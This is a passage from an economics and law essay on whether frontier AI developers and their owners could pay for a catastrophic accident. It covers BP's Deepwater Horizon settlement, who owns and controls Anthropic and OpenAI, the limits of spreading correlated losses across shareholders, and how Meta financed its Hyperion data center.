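Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta could probably pay $500bn by borrowing and repaying the money from later earnings, but they would have to give up a great deal of investment. Amazon spent almost all of its 2025 operating cash flow on data centers, warehouses and equipment, leaving about $11bn.

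The $2,000bn loss is different because interest at 5 percent would add $100bn a year. If each company paid an amount equal to its entire 2025 operating cash flow every year, Alphabet would take about 19 years to clear the debt and Meta about 41. Both would have to stop building data centers throughout, and their earnings would probably collapse long before they finished paying. Victims therefore could not count on full payment, even if the company was worth more than $2,000bn on paper just before the accident. At least some of the four companies would be, since Trout valued each in the low trillions.

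### How BP paid for Deepwater Horizon

BP is the best example of a company that stayed in business while paying an enormous bill. An explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in April 2010 killed 11 workers and started a spill that lasted 87 days. BP's captive insurer covered only $700m. In 2016 BP estimated that the spill would cost it about $62bn before tax and $44bn after tax, and later claims raised the pre-tax figure above $65bn.

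That was more than a third of BP's market value before the accident, and several times its cash. BP managed it in four ways:

- It agreed in June 2010 to put $20bn into a trust fund for claims, and spread the payments over several years.
- It paid shareholders no dividends for three quarters.
- It sold about $38bn of oil fields and other assets by the end of 2012.
- It settled with the federal government and five states for $20.8bn, payable over as many as 18 years.

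BP raised money to pay for the Gulf of Mexico spill by selling assets rather than new shares. By June 2010 its market value had fallen by roughly $90bn, more than the accident eventually cost, so it would have had to sell new shares very cheaply. Investors could not know when the leak would stop or how much the courts would award. Selling assets avoided this problem because the buyer of an Egyptian gas field or a Canadian pipeline did not have to take on BP's liability for the spill.

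Paying over many years helped BP at some cost to the recipients. If BP had paid the $20.8bn in 18 equal yearly amounts without interest, the settlement would have been worth only about $13.5bn at the start, assuming money could otherwise earn 5 percent a year. Governments can usually wait for payment, but a family without a house or a hospital with ruined equipment often can't.

A frontier developer could follow this example only if it had a steady income and assets it could sell separately. BP's bill equalled a little over two years of its operating cash flow before the spill. A bill in the same proportion would be about $390bn for Alphabet, $270bn for Meta and $18bn for Anthropic, based on the $3.9bn Anthropic's operations generated in the first half of 2026. Anthropic could pay much more than that from the cash it has now, but only once. BP's customers kept buying oil throughout the spill,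 whereas an AI developer that had used up its cash would need customers to keep buying the kind of product that had caused the accident.

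## Who owns the frontier developers and how diversified they are

A $20bn award would use less than a tenth of Anthropic's cash, but its shareholders together would still be $20bn poorer. How much that would hurt them depends on how much of their wealth is in Anthropic, which is a few percent for some owners and nearly everything for others.

The diversification argument can be split into two tests. An owner passes the wealth test if their holding in the company is a small part of their total wealth, for which Smith's figure of 5 percent is a reasonable upper limit. A company passes the control test if the people who choose its directors and set its policies pass the wealth test. The control test matters because diversified shareholders can make a company risk-neutral only if somebody acts on their wishes.

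### Anthropic

Two of Anthropic's competitors together own more than a quarter of it. When trading began in November, Amazon held 14.6 percent, worth about $161bn at the $83 sale price, and Google held 13.4 percent, worth about $147bn (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). Amazon also has notes that it can't yet convert into shares because its stake is capped, and it chose not to waive the cap. If all the notes were converted, Amazon would own 23.6 percent.

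Each of Anthropic's seven founders has about 240 million shares, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*. At $83 a share, each founder's stake is worth about $20bn.

| Holder | Share of stock outstanding | Say in choosing the seven directors |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6% | none |
| Google | 13.4% | none |
| Seven founders | between 12% and 13% | 50.1% of the vote for three directors |
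| Buyers in the public sale | about 8% | part of the other 49.9% |
| Employees, earlier investors and others | about half | part of the other 49.9%, if their shares have votes |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | none | chooses four directors |

The founders' votes come from a single special share that has no claim on profits, called Class F in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Public shareholders therefore cannot outvote the founders when the founders agree. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that if most of the founders can't agree, the special share's votes split the same way as the ordinary shareholders' votes.

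The Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, including the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke. The filing describes them as "financially disinterested". Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, so the trust's board majority may not give it the final say.

Most of Anthropic's large outside owners probably pass the wealth test, but the company fails the control test. The founders are about as undiversified as owners can be. The trustees have no financial stake, so they neither gain from a risky release nor lose from an accident. In Smith's formula, an owner's preferred risk tolerance grows without limit as their holding shrinks to zero. For the trustees, this means only that they have no financial reason to prefer one policy to another, so their caution has to come from their duties and beliefs.

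Some of Anthropic's suppliers are also shareholders. The seven partners that bought non-voting shares in November were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC (Anthropic, 2026). Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, points out that suppliers' contracts give them rights that their shares don't, such as conditions on when Anthropic can draw financing. A worried supplier could use these rights to demand more care, though Zinner warns that having them doesn't show that any supplier has used them to press the company.

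### OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, controls OpenAI. Pritchard (2026), in *Who Owns ChatGPT?*, puts the Foundation's stake at 26 percent and Microsoft's at 27 percent, and notes that only the Foundation appoints the board. Those percentages date from a reorganization in October 2025, and OpenAI's share sales since then have probably reduced them.

Microsoft is a large, profitable company with many other businesses, but if an accident ruined OpenAI, Microsoft would lose a major customer as well as an investment. Bishop (2026) reports in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that OpenAI generated $10bn of revenue for Microsoft in the quarter to September 2026, about 11 percent of Microsoft's total.

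The Japanese investment company SoftBank is much more exposed. It has put $64.6bn into OpenAI and owns about 13 percent, a stake that would be worth roughly $160bn at OpenAI's last reported valuation. It paid for its latest $10bn of shares with money raised from bonds, according to 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026). Borrowing makes a given loss a larger share of SoftBank's equity.

Sam Altman received no shares in the 2025 reorganization. Like Anthropic's trustees, he and the Foundation's directors have great influence but little direct financial interest in the share price. The Foundation itself does have a significant financial interest in it.

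### Charities and employees that depend on one stock

The OpenAI Foundation began 2025 with about $14m on hand, according to a tax filing described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It ended the year with $167bn, nearly all of it in OpenAI shares and rights to receive more, so it clearly fails the wealth test.

If OpenAI's value halved, the Foundation would lose more than $80bn. It gave away only about $41m in 2025, so it could keep up that level of grants for a very long time. The loss would fall on the people it would have helped later. There are many of them, and each might lose only a little, so the concentration is less alarming than it looks. But one of the Foundation's priorities is reducing the harm that AI does. If an OpenAI model caused a disaster, the Foundation would have less money for that work when people needed it most.

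Anthropic has made charitable funding depend on its share price in a similar way. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the company put 846.8 million of its own shares, worth about $74bn on November 23, into a charitable fund. About half of its employees also take part in a donation program, in which the company adds one share for each share they pledge, or three for longer-serving staff. With the larger match, a $1 fall in the share price reduces the value of the donation by $4 for every share the employee pledged.

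Employees who keep their shares have both their pay and their savings in one company, and most can't sell for up to 180 days after the public sale. They are the least diversified group relative to their resources. A founder who lost 90 percent of a $22bn fortune would still have $2.2bn, while an engineer might lose a job and the money for a house at the same time. Employees have little formal say over the company, but they can refuse to do dangerous work, and a developer would struggle to replace many of them at once.

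### Other developers

Founders also control several of the older and larger companies. The percentages below are approximate. Those for Meta, Alphabet and Amazon come from the companies' 2025 statements to shareholders.

| Developer | Who bears most of a loss | Who has the votes | Passes the control test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Funds and other public investors | Mark Zuckerberg, with 61% of votes and 13% of shares | No |
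| Alphabet | Funds and other public investors | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half of votes and about 12% of shares | No |
| Amazon | Funds and other public investors | All shareholders in proportion, including Jeff Bezos with about 9% | Largely |
| Microsoft | Funds and other public investors | All shareholders in proportion | Largely |
| SpaceX with xAI | Elon Musk and private investors | Musk, who had about 79% of votes and 42% of shares before the merger with xAI | No |
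| DeepSeek | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng | Liang, who had about 84% of the company in early 2025 | No |

Amazon and Microsoft largely pass, but not fully, because they are run day to day by managers, who can't diversify their careers. A large index fund, which buys shares in all the companies on a published list, can still vote against directors at either company with a real chance of being on the winning side. At Meta or Alphabet, it can't win a vote that the founders oppose.

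Musk's position is unusual because of its size. At the price of SpaceX's public sale in June 2026, just a fifth of the company would be worth about $350bn. He also owns a large part of Tesla, so he has two main investments, but he is far from passing the wealth test.

Founder control is common in other industries too. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41 percent of American companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Ritter also found that technology companies with more than one class beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class trailed slightly. These returns suggest that founder control doesn't usually harm other shareholders. They don't measure harm to outsiders, which reduces returns only when the company has to pay for it.

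### Looking through the corporate owners

Losses at Anthropic fall partly on the shareholders of Amazon and Google, including many people who have never bought Anthropic shares. If Anthropic paid out $20bn, Amazon's stake would lose about $2.9bn and Google's about $2.7bn. Either loss would be about a tenth of one percent of the value of a company worth $2.5tn, and it would be spread across millions of shareholders.

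An index fund that owns 1 percent of Amazon, 1 percent of Alphabet and 1 percent of the shares Anthropic sold to the public holds about 0.08 percent of Anthropic directly and another 0.28 percent through Amazon and Alphabet. This helps spread risk, because few households would have put much money into Anthropic while it was private.

It also means people are less diversified than a list of their investments suggests. Someone who owns all three companies has bought part of Anthropic three times. PitchBook (2026) warns that Amazon and Google are Anthropic's largest investors as well as its largest commercial partners, so a change in either relationship would affect Anthropic's revenue and ownership together. Amazon and Google also depend on Anthropic, which has promised to spend at least $121bn with Google and $110bn with Amazon over the next several years. They would lose much of that business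 if Anthropic failed.

If Anthropic became worthless, Amazon would lose its $161bn stake, about 6 percent of its own $2.5tn value. Its unconverted notes, worth another $128bn at the sale price, could bring the loss to more than 11 percent, though Amazon might recover something as a creditor. A diversified household could still absorb such a loss easily if nothing else went wrong.

Because Google competes with Anthropic, its parent, Alphabet, would win back part of the loss on its Anthropic stake if customers left Anthropic's Claude for Google's Gemini. Chip suppliers would also recover lost sales if the customers' new provider bought the same chips. But these gains depend on people losing trust in one developer rather than in AI generally.

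Recent share prices suggest that investors often treat AI companies as a group. SoftBank's shares fell 15 percent on November 25, according to Morningstar's *SoftBank Group Shares Tumble to Lowest in Over a Year* (2026), and the chipmakers Kioxia and SK Hynix fell 14 and 11 percent. The report connects SoftBank's fall partly to Anthropic's shaky stock market debut, even though SoftBank is a major investor in a rival of Anthropic. This is only indirect evidence because no accident had happened, but a disaster at one developer could easily have a similar effect on the owners of the others.

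None of this gives victims more money. Amazon is a shareholder like any other, so limited liability protects its warehouses and cash from Anthropic's debts. Any loss of Anthropic's value is spread across Amazon's own shareholders too, but the maximum loss is the same.

### How owners of several developers see the race

Shareholders who own competing companies also have different interests from founders who own only one. Suppose the example developer, worth $1,000bn, could delay a release for six months. The delay would remove a 1 percent chance of an accident that made its shares worthless, saving its owners $10bn on average. It would also add 5 percentage points to the chance that a rival took all of its business, costing them $50bn on average.

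Founders with all their money in the developer would release the model at once, because either outcome would ruin them and the delay makes ruin more likely. But if the rival gained everything the developer lost, an investor who owned the same fraction of both companies would lose nothing when customers moved between them. That investor would want the delay and would gain that fraction of $10bn, minus whatever the delay cost them in late sales.

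Index funds come close to this position for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, and for the parts of Anthropic and OpenAI that those companies own. They don't own much of DeepSeek, so they would still lose if customers moved there. Their broad ownership is a good reason to expect diversified owners to be more patient than founders, as well as better able to bear losses. They also have a reason to care about damage to the rest of the economy. But they have little power at most of the companies where patience would matter.

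### Whether concentrated founders are more careful

A founder with 90 percent of their wealth in the company and a relative risk aversion of 2 would pay about nine times their expected loss to remove a 1 percent chance of its ruin. We might therefore expect founders to be more careful than index funds. Some evidence for this comes from a 2011 study of European companies by Mara Faccio, Maria-Teresa Marchica and Roberto Mura, which found that companies with diversified large shareholders made riskier investments than those whose large shareholders had most of their money in one place. But the study measured risk by how much profits varied, and a company can have steady profits for years while running a small risk of a catastrophe.

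The calculation also assumes that losing 90 percent of a fortune is equally bad at every level of wealth. That seems wrong for someone who would still be a billionaire. If extra money means very little to the founders, they have little financial reason either to fear an accident or to rush. Their decisions would then depend more on things like ambition, rivalry and their beliefs about AI. This fits Trout's suspicion that Musk and Altman wouldn't act very differently if their companies had more money at stake.

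Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, although the filing calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. A donor may think the second billion dollars does nearly as much good as the first, and so be almost neutral about risk to the money they plan to give away. That view is less plausible for $112bn, the Associated Press's estimate of the seven pledges' combined value, because the best projects would get money first.

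Founders' beliefs about the danger probably matter more than any of this. Anthropic's founders know about the danger, since the company warns in its filing of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". They may still think that their company is less likely than others to cause a disaster. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve AI. A founder who believes this could lose a large fortune by being too slow as well as by being careless.

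Concentrated ownership therefore probably makes founders more careful about a danger they take seriously and can reduce without falling behind competitors. It's much less useful against a rare disaster that they think won't happen to them, or one they could prevent only through a costly delay.

### What changes when a developer goes public

A public listing lets owners diversify, but not immediately. In Anthropic's public sale, existing shareholders sold only about 24 million shares, or $2bn worth, and its founders can't sell most of their shares for up to a year. Based on the figures in *Anthropic IPO Preview*, new investors bought only about 4 percent of SpaceX in its public sale.

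As these limits expire, founders and employees can sell shares to funds and buy other investments. More of any future loss would then fall on people who can bear it more easily. The control test is harder to pass, because Anthropic's founders keep their 50.1 percent of the general vote however many shares they sell or give away. The special share lapses only if, for 90 days, fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds it.

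A founder who gave away or sold 98 percent of their Anthropic stock would have about 4.8 million shares left, worth $400m at the sale price. If they kept the proceeds in index funds, the remaining shares would be about 2 percent of their wealth. They would pass the wealth test and still help control the company. In theory, they would weigh the cost of an accident against the cost of preventing it much as other diversified shareholders do, since they would bear the same small fraction of each. But they would also have less money to lose if they acted out of ambition or rivalry.

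OpenAI said in June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft filing for a public offering but had not decided on a date. Public trading would make it much easier for the OpenAI Foundation and SoftBank to sell their shares gradually. If the Foundation sold half of its stake, the other half could become worthless and the Foundation would still have tens of billions of dollars for its other work.

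## Losses that hit the whole economy at once

If the OpenAI Foundation sold half of its shares and bought an index fund, it would be much less exposed to a failure at OpenAI alone. The fund would help less if the same accident also hurt the chipmakers, cloud companies and banks in it. Such an accident would violate Arrow and Lind's condition that a loss be independent of people's other income.

### The part of the premium that does not shrink

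When n people share a loss L equally and their other income is fixed, their premiums add up to about ½Aσ²/n. Now let each person's other income, y, vary as well. Someone who bears L/n is left with y − L/n, and the variance of that amount is

var(y) + σ²/n² − 2cov(y, L)/n.

The covariance, cov(y, L), is negative if the loss tends to arrive when income is low. The first term would be there without the shared loss, so it drops out. Multiplying the other two by ½A and adding up over n people gives a total premium of about

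½Aσ²/n − A × cov(y, L).

The first part is the old premium. The second part doesn't contain n, so spreading the risk over more people doesn't reduce it. If the number of people doubles, each of them bears half as much of this risk, but twice as many people bear it. When the covariance is negative, the second part is a cost.

Magill also analyzes a case where one common cause, such as the business cycle, affects both people's incomes and the project. The premium that remains is proportional to how strongly the project responds to that cause. A project that does well when everything else does badly has a negative premium, because it works as insurance and people would pay more than its average return for it.

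Economists measure a project's share of this systematic risk by its beta. *The Welfare Cost of Ignoring the Beta* (Gollier, 2025) defines beta as the percentage change in a project's benefits when total consumption changes by 1 percent. Arrow and Lind's conclusion is correct for a beta of zero, but *The relevance and the limits of the Arrow-Lind Theorem* (Baumstark and Gollier, 2014) argues that many people applied it to public projects in general. Baumstark and Gollier think this mistake made risky public investments look too cheap and helped the public sector to grow in several Western countries.

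### A 1 percent chance of losing $2,000bn

Suppose a group of people faces a 1 percent chance of a $2,000bn loss, so the expected loss is $20bn. They split any loss equally and have no limited liability, so they must pay all of it. Each person has a relative risk aversion of 2 and normally has $1m of wealth. The table shows what the whole group would pay in advance, out of normal wealth, to be rid of the risk.

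| People sharing the loss | Other wealth unaffected | Other wealth 10% lower when the loss arrives | Other wealth 30% lower when the loss arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million ($200,000 each) | $24.9bn | $31.6bn | $56.8bn |
| 100 million ($20,000 each) | $20.4bn | $25.2bn | $42.0bn |
| 1 billion ($2,000 each) | $20.0bn | $24.7bn | $40.9bn |
| No limit on numbers | $20.0bn | $24.7bn | $40.8bn |

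In the first column of figures, the premium disappears as the group grows. In the other two, it settles at about $4.7bn and $20.8bn. The reason is that a dollar matters more to people who have just become poorer. With a relative risk aversion of 2, it matters 1/0.9², or 1.23, times as much after a 10 percent fall in wealth, and 1/0.7², or 2.04, times as much after a 30 percent fall. (Magill's formula gives 2.02 for the second case, because it assumes that people pay to avoid the risk in bad times as well as good.)

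Attitudes to risk hardly affected the result for independent losses, but they matter a lot here. With a relative risk aversion of 5, near the low end of the estimates Smith collected, the group would pay about $34bn in the 10 percent case and $119bn in the 30 percent case.

Living standards would probably fall much less than share prices, though. American share prices fell by more than half between October 2007 and March 2009, while total consumer spending fell by only a few percent. Most people live mainly on wages, which are steadier than share prices. The 10 percent case would therefore be a very severe slump for the average household, but an ordinary bad year for someone who lives on investments.

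### Losses too large to divide into small shares

The top row of the table shows the effect of large shares. In the 30 percent case, the wealth of each of the 10 million people falls from $700,000 to $500,000, at which point a dollar matters four times as much to them as usual. The group would pay 2.8 times the expected loss. The multiples of 1.23 and 2.04 apply only when a share is too small to meaningfully change a person's wealth.

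Spreading the loss over more people solves this problem only if the loss stays the same size. Foldes and Rees point out that some projects, such as a national electricity grid, have to grow with the population. The damage from a grid failure grows in the same way. If a long blackout costs $20,000 per household, the total is $2 trillion in a country of 100 million households and $4 trillion in a country of 200 million, so sharing the loss equally leaves each household bearing $20,000 in both countries.

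Anthony Fisher raised this objection to Arrow and Lind in *Environmental Externalities and the Arrow-Lind Public Investment Theorem* (1973). If each of n people faces a harm with variance v, their risk premiums total about n × ½Av, which rises with the population instead of shrinking.

Damages can do little about a harm of this kind. Suppose the blackout costs every household $20,000 and every household owns the same fraction of the developer. If a court orders the developer to pay, the households compensate themselves with their own money. Everyone has lost the same amount, so the award can't shift the loss to anyone better off. An award still helps if some people lose much more than others, such as patients who depend on electric ventilators, or if the owners are richer than the victims.

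### How much of the stock market depends on AI

Investors have no agreed list of companies that depend on AI. Apple earns most of its money from phones, and Microsoft would still sell office software if demand for AI collapsed. Some power companies and builders, though, now rely heavily on new data centers. In October 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee noted that the five largest companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, made up close to 30 percent of the index, the highest share in 50 years. Most of the five were investing heavily in AI or selling the chips for it. Anthropic and SpaceX, two more very large AI companies, have since gone public.

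If the household with $200,000 of savings keeps it all in an index fund, and companies making up 30 percent of the fund lose half their value after an accident, the household loses $30,000. At most $2,000 of this comes from the developer that caused the accident, which makes up 1 percent of the fund. These figures are only illustrative, but they show that holding a small stake in each company gives little protection when many companies fall together.

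In 2025, the Bank of England's committee warned that the risk of a sharp market correction had increased, and financial firms surveyed by the Federal Reserve named a turn in sentiment about AI as a possible shock. The chief economist of the International Monetary Fund thought an AI bust was unlikely to cause a financial crisis because companies had paid for most of the investment with their own cash instead of debt. Since then, data center owners and investors such as SoftBank have borrowed more, which weakens his argument.

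These warnings were mostly about investors losing faith in AI profits. An AI accident could cause the same loss of faith, and also destroy property and lead to lawsuits. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) predicts that any AI event bad enough to count as a catastrophe would make AI shares fall sharply. Investors who insure others against hurricanes don't have this problem, because a storm in Florida has little effect on share prices.

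The article proposes bonds whose buyers would lose their money in an AI catastrophe, and estimates that buyers would want 10 to 14 percent a year for an expected annual loss of 2 percent. That is five to seven times the expected loss, far more than the multiples in the table. Much of the difference is probably because nobody knows the real probability of a catastrophe. AI Frontiers suggests that buyers could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. This would work for an individual buyer, but it would not reduce the total loss, because whoever took the other side of the bet would lose more.

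### Whether the state can bear such a loss more cheaply

Sandmo's reply to Arrow and Lind implies that a government cannot eliminate the risk from losses that are correlated with the rest of the economy. Its tax revenue also falls in a slump, just as more people need help.

The state can, however, spread a loss over many years, an advantage that Arrow and Lind's argument leaves out. Magill calls the lack of a time dimension the most obvious defect of his own version. A government that borrows $2,000bn at 2 percent above inflation can repay it over 30 years at about $89bn a year. Split among 100 million households, that is about $890 each a year instead of $20,000 each at once, and they would pay most of it after the slump had ended. A damaged company would have to borrow on much worse terms, if it could borrow at all.

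Government borrowing helps only if incomes recover and lenders still trust the government. If an accident made the country permanently poorer, future taxpayers would be poorer too. Shareholders have their own advantage when the damage is confined to one country, because many of them live elsewhere and their incomes would be unaffected. An accident that hit every large economy would remove most of that advantage.

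The state therefore does better with losses that move with the economy mainly when the slump is temporary. Governments may also do too little to prevent such losses. Gollier reports that nearly all countries with published guidelines ignore beta in the discount rate they use to evaluate public projects, which is the yearly reduction they apply to future benefits. These countries therefore give no extra weight to policies that help most in bad times, such as stricter building rules for earthquakes or spare hospital capacity for pandemics.

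France is the exception, discounting near-future benefits at 1.2 percent plus 2 percent times the project's beta. At those rates, an average benefit of $100 in ten years is worth $73 today if beta is 1, $89 if beta is zero and $108 if beta is −1. Spare transformers that limited the damage from an AI attack on the grid would be most useful in the worst years, so their benefits would be valued at the upper end of this range. A government that discounted those benefits like the earnings of a toll road, which are highest when the economy is booming, would buy too few transformers.

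Gollier estimates that using one discount rate for every project does as much harm as permanently cutting consumption by 15 to 45 percent. The estimate comes from a highly simplified model in which private investors also use a single rate, so the direction of the effect is much more believable than its size.

### Why owners of the whole market should want more care

Limited liability protects shareholders from a company's debts, but not from the damage the company does to their other investments. Armour and Gordon (2014), in *Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value*, used this fact to challenge the usual view that diversified owners want companies to take more risk than managers would like. They were writing about large banks after the 2008 financial crisis.

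In their example, a bank's shares are worth $1m. A manager owns half, and diversified shareholders own the other half along with $100m of shares in other companies. The bank can adopt a strategy with a 90 percent chance of gaining $333,000 and a 10 percent chance of ruin. On average, this gains the bank's shareholders about $200,000, split equally between the manager and the diversified shareholders. But the bank's failure would also reduce the value of every other company by 10 percent, so the strategy costs the diversified shareholders an average of $1m on their other shares. Overall, they lose about $900,000 on average, while the manager gains about $100,000.

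The bank's share price would rise anyway. A diversified investor who sold the bank's shares would still lose $1m on average through the other companies and would miss the $100,000 gain, so holding the shares remains worthwhile. Managers who follow the share price would therefore take a risk that most of their shareholders would reject.

The same reasoning applies to the example developer, worth $1,000bn, and its possible $2,000bn accident. Suppose $1,200bn of the harm falls on other listed companies and $800bn on households. The developer pays out its entire $1,000bn, so each victim recovers half of their losses. Investors who own the whole stock market lose $1,000bn on the developer and another $600bn in uncompensated damage to the other companies. The next table uses the same formula as before to show how much the developer would spend on care, depending on whose losses it counted.

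| Losses the developer takes into account | Size of loss | Spending on care | Chance of accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its shareholders' losses on their shares in the developer | $1,000bn | $2.2bn | 0.32% |
| All losses of investors who own the whole market | $1,600bn | $3.0bn | 0.25% |
| Everyone's losses | $2,000bn | $3.5bn | 0.22% |

If the developer did what these investors wanted, it would make up about two-thirds of the shortfall in care that limited liability causes. Owners of the whole market would also dislike the accident because their holdings would all lose value at once, which is the effect the covariance term captures.

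### Banks and AI developers

Armour and Gordon were more cautious about companies other than banks. They accepted that a nuclear plant or a deep-sea oil well could damage the whole economy, but they saw three differences from banks. People can sue for physical injury and property damage, but usually not for purely financial losses. An oil spill may bankrupt an oil company, but the bankruptcy doesn't cause the spill, whereas a bank's collapse itself hurts everyone else. Governments therefore rescue failing banks but put pressure on companies like BP. Armour and Gordon think BP agreed to its compensation fund largely because it feared losing the right to drill in American territory.

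Frontier developers fall somewhere between the two. An AI agent that destroyed power stations would leave many people able to sue for physical damage. But Armour and Gordon mention faulty software as one nonfinancial product that could cause purely financial losses, and a model that stopped payments for a week might do that. The developer would then owe less than the harm it caused, even if it had enough money to cover all of it, and its shareholders' wider interests would matter more.

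A developer's collapse could cause further harm if thousands of businesses ran on its models and its suppliers had borrowed against its contracts. That would give a government a reason to rescue it. The comparison with banks is only partly right, because for now customers can switch to another developer far more easily than the economy can replace a failed banking system.

Armour and Gordon cite studies in which banks with a controlling shareholder took more risk before the 2008 financial crisis, and banks whose chief executives had stronger incentives to raise the share price lost more. These findings fit their theory and count against the hope that concentrated owners will be more careful. They are weaker evidence that diversified owners restrained risk-taking, because banks without a controlling shareholder may have had more cautious managers.

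### Whether these investors can act on their interests

Among frontier developers, investors with broad portfolios have a realistic chance of winning a shareholder vote mainly at Amazon and Microsoft. Even there, someone has to organize the effort, and most people who own the whole market do so through an index fund run by a large investment firm.

Such a firm has little to gain from the work. Suppose its clients own 8 percent of every listed company and it charges them 0.05 percent of their assets a year. If it ran a campaign that removed a 1 percent chance of the $2,000bn accident, investors in the whole market would gain $16bn on average and its clients would gain $1.28bn. The firm would collect about $640,000 more in fees each year. Its competitors' clients would benefit just as much without paying for the campaign, so the firm's returns would look no better than theirs. Armour and Gordon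 expected this to keep most large investment firms passive.

The investors who put pressure on managers usually hold a big stake in one company and want its share price to rise. At most companies this pressure also suits diversified shareholders, but it makes matters worse when an accident at the company would damage the rest of the market.

Delaware law does not require directors to consider the harm their company does to its shareholders' other investments. In 2024 a Delaware court dismissed a suit by a Meta shareholder who argued that Meta's directors should do so, holding that directors owe their duties to people as shareholders of that particular company. *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) points to an older case that left directors more freedom. Sinclair, an oil company, had its subsidiary Sinven pay out large dividends, which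 did not maximize Sinven's value as a separate company. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed the dividends because every shareholder received the same amount per share. Directors may therefore have some room to protect shareholders' wider interests, but shareholders can't easily force them to.

Armour and Gordon thought investors might achieve more by lobbying together for stricter rules, although they had seen little of this after the financial crisis. They proposed making directors and officers of the most important financial firms personally liable if they negligently failed to oversee dangerous risks and the firm then suffered a large loss. Shareholders could sue while the firm was still solvent, so the claim would not depend on a bankruptcy that the government might prevent. A similar rule for AI developers would put pressure on the people who approve releases, but it would add almost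 nothing to what victims could collect, because few directors have billions of dollars.

### People who own no shares

Even investors who owned every listed company and controlled all the votes would ignore some harm. In the example, they ignore the $400bn of damage to households that the developer can't pay for. If all $2,000bn of the harm fell on households, these investors would lose only the developer's $1,000bn value, and owning the rest of the market would give them no extra reason to be careful unless the households cut their spending.

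Many of the people at risk own few shares or none. The richest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of the shares held by American households, and most people in poor countries have no stock market investments. A death also reduces a portfolio's value only through lost sales and lost work, which are a small part of the harm to the person and their family.

Some harms to the public could raise profits. If companies used AI to push down wages, workers would lose income and shareholders who own stock across the whole market might gain. Those shareholders are most useful as a check on accidents that damage other businesses, such as power cuts and banking failures, and much less useful when the victims are mainly people who live on their wages.

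## Subsidiaries, leases and separate financing companies

So far, the example developer has been a single company that owns its chips and buildings. But most large businesses are groups of companies, and much of the equipment that AI developers use belongs to companies outside their group. If victims win a judgment against one of these companies, they generally can't collect from the others.

Asset partitioning means dividing assets into sets so that creditors of one set can't claim the others. The law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman described its two halves in *The Essential Role of Organizational Law* (2000). Limited liability protects the owners' assets from the company's creditors, and the other half protects the company's assets from the owners' creditors. If a shareholder in an AI developer goes bankrupt, the shareholder's creditors can take the shares but not the developer's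 chips.

The same rule applies when the owner is a company. Suppose a developer owns a fifth of a data center company and then becomes insolvent. The developer's creditors, including any victims, can take the stake but not the data center. The stake may be worth very little, because the data center company has to pay its own lenders before its owners get anything.

Hansmann and Kraakman thought this second half was the more important contribution of company law. A company could get much of the benefit of limited liability by writing it into its contracts with lenders and suppliers. But protecting the company's assets from its shareholders' creditors by contract would require every shareholder to get a waiver from everyone they might ever owe money to, and nobody could check that every shareholder had done so.

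### Why companies divide their assets

Partitioning makes lending cheaper because each lender has less to watch. A lender to a data center company has to study a building, a lease and an electricity contract, while a lender to the whole developer also has to judge whether its next model will sell and whether anyone will sue over it. Partitioning also lets specialized lenders finance the part of the business they understand. Pension funds and insurers, for example, often want steady payments over many years.

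AI companies also need more money than their own businesses produce. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41bn. He expects Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet together to invest more than $800bn in 2026, exceeding their combined operating cash flow for the first time.

In *The Death of Liability* (1996), the law professor Lynn LoPucki argued that companies could also use partitioning to escape damages. They could put their valuable assets in one company and their dangerous work in another, which would rent everything it needed and own almost nothing. LoPucki thought computers were making such structures cheap enough to spread widely, and that liability would eventually stop working as a result.

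James White replied in 1998 that the accounts of large public companies showed little sign of them putting assets beyond victims' reach, as LoPucki had predicted. Large companies have kept paying large damages since then, including BP's $65bn, so the prediction was too sweeping. But LoPucki was right that the technique works, and a structure set up for legitimate reasons can still reduce what victims can collect.

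### Meta's Hyperion data center

Meta's deal for its Hyperion campus in Louisiana is a good example because Meta published the main terms. It works in four steps.

1. A joint venture owns the campus. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl have 80 percent of it and Meta has 20 percent, as Meta (2025) announced. Meta contributed land and unfinished buildings, Blue Owl's funds put in about $7bn in cash, and Meta took out about $3bn.
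2. Bond investors provide most of the money. A financing vehicle called Beignet Investor raised $27.3bn of debt, according to IFR. The investment manager PIMCO's funds were the biggest buyer, as its lawyers at Greenberg Traurig (2025) confirm, and BlackRock bought more than $3bn of the bonds (Fortune, 2025). The vehicle owes this debt, not Meta (Insurance Journal, 2026).
3. Meta rents the whole campus once it is complete. The leases last four years, with options to extend, and the vehicle uses the rent to repay the bonds.
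4. Meta guarantees part of the campus's value for the first 16 years. If it leaves and the campus has lost too much value, Meta must make a payment, up to a cap.

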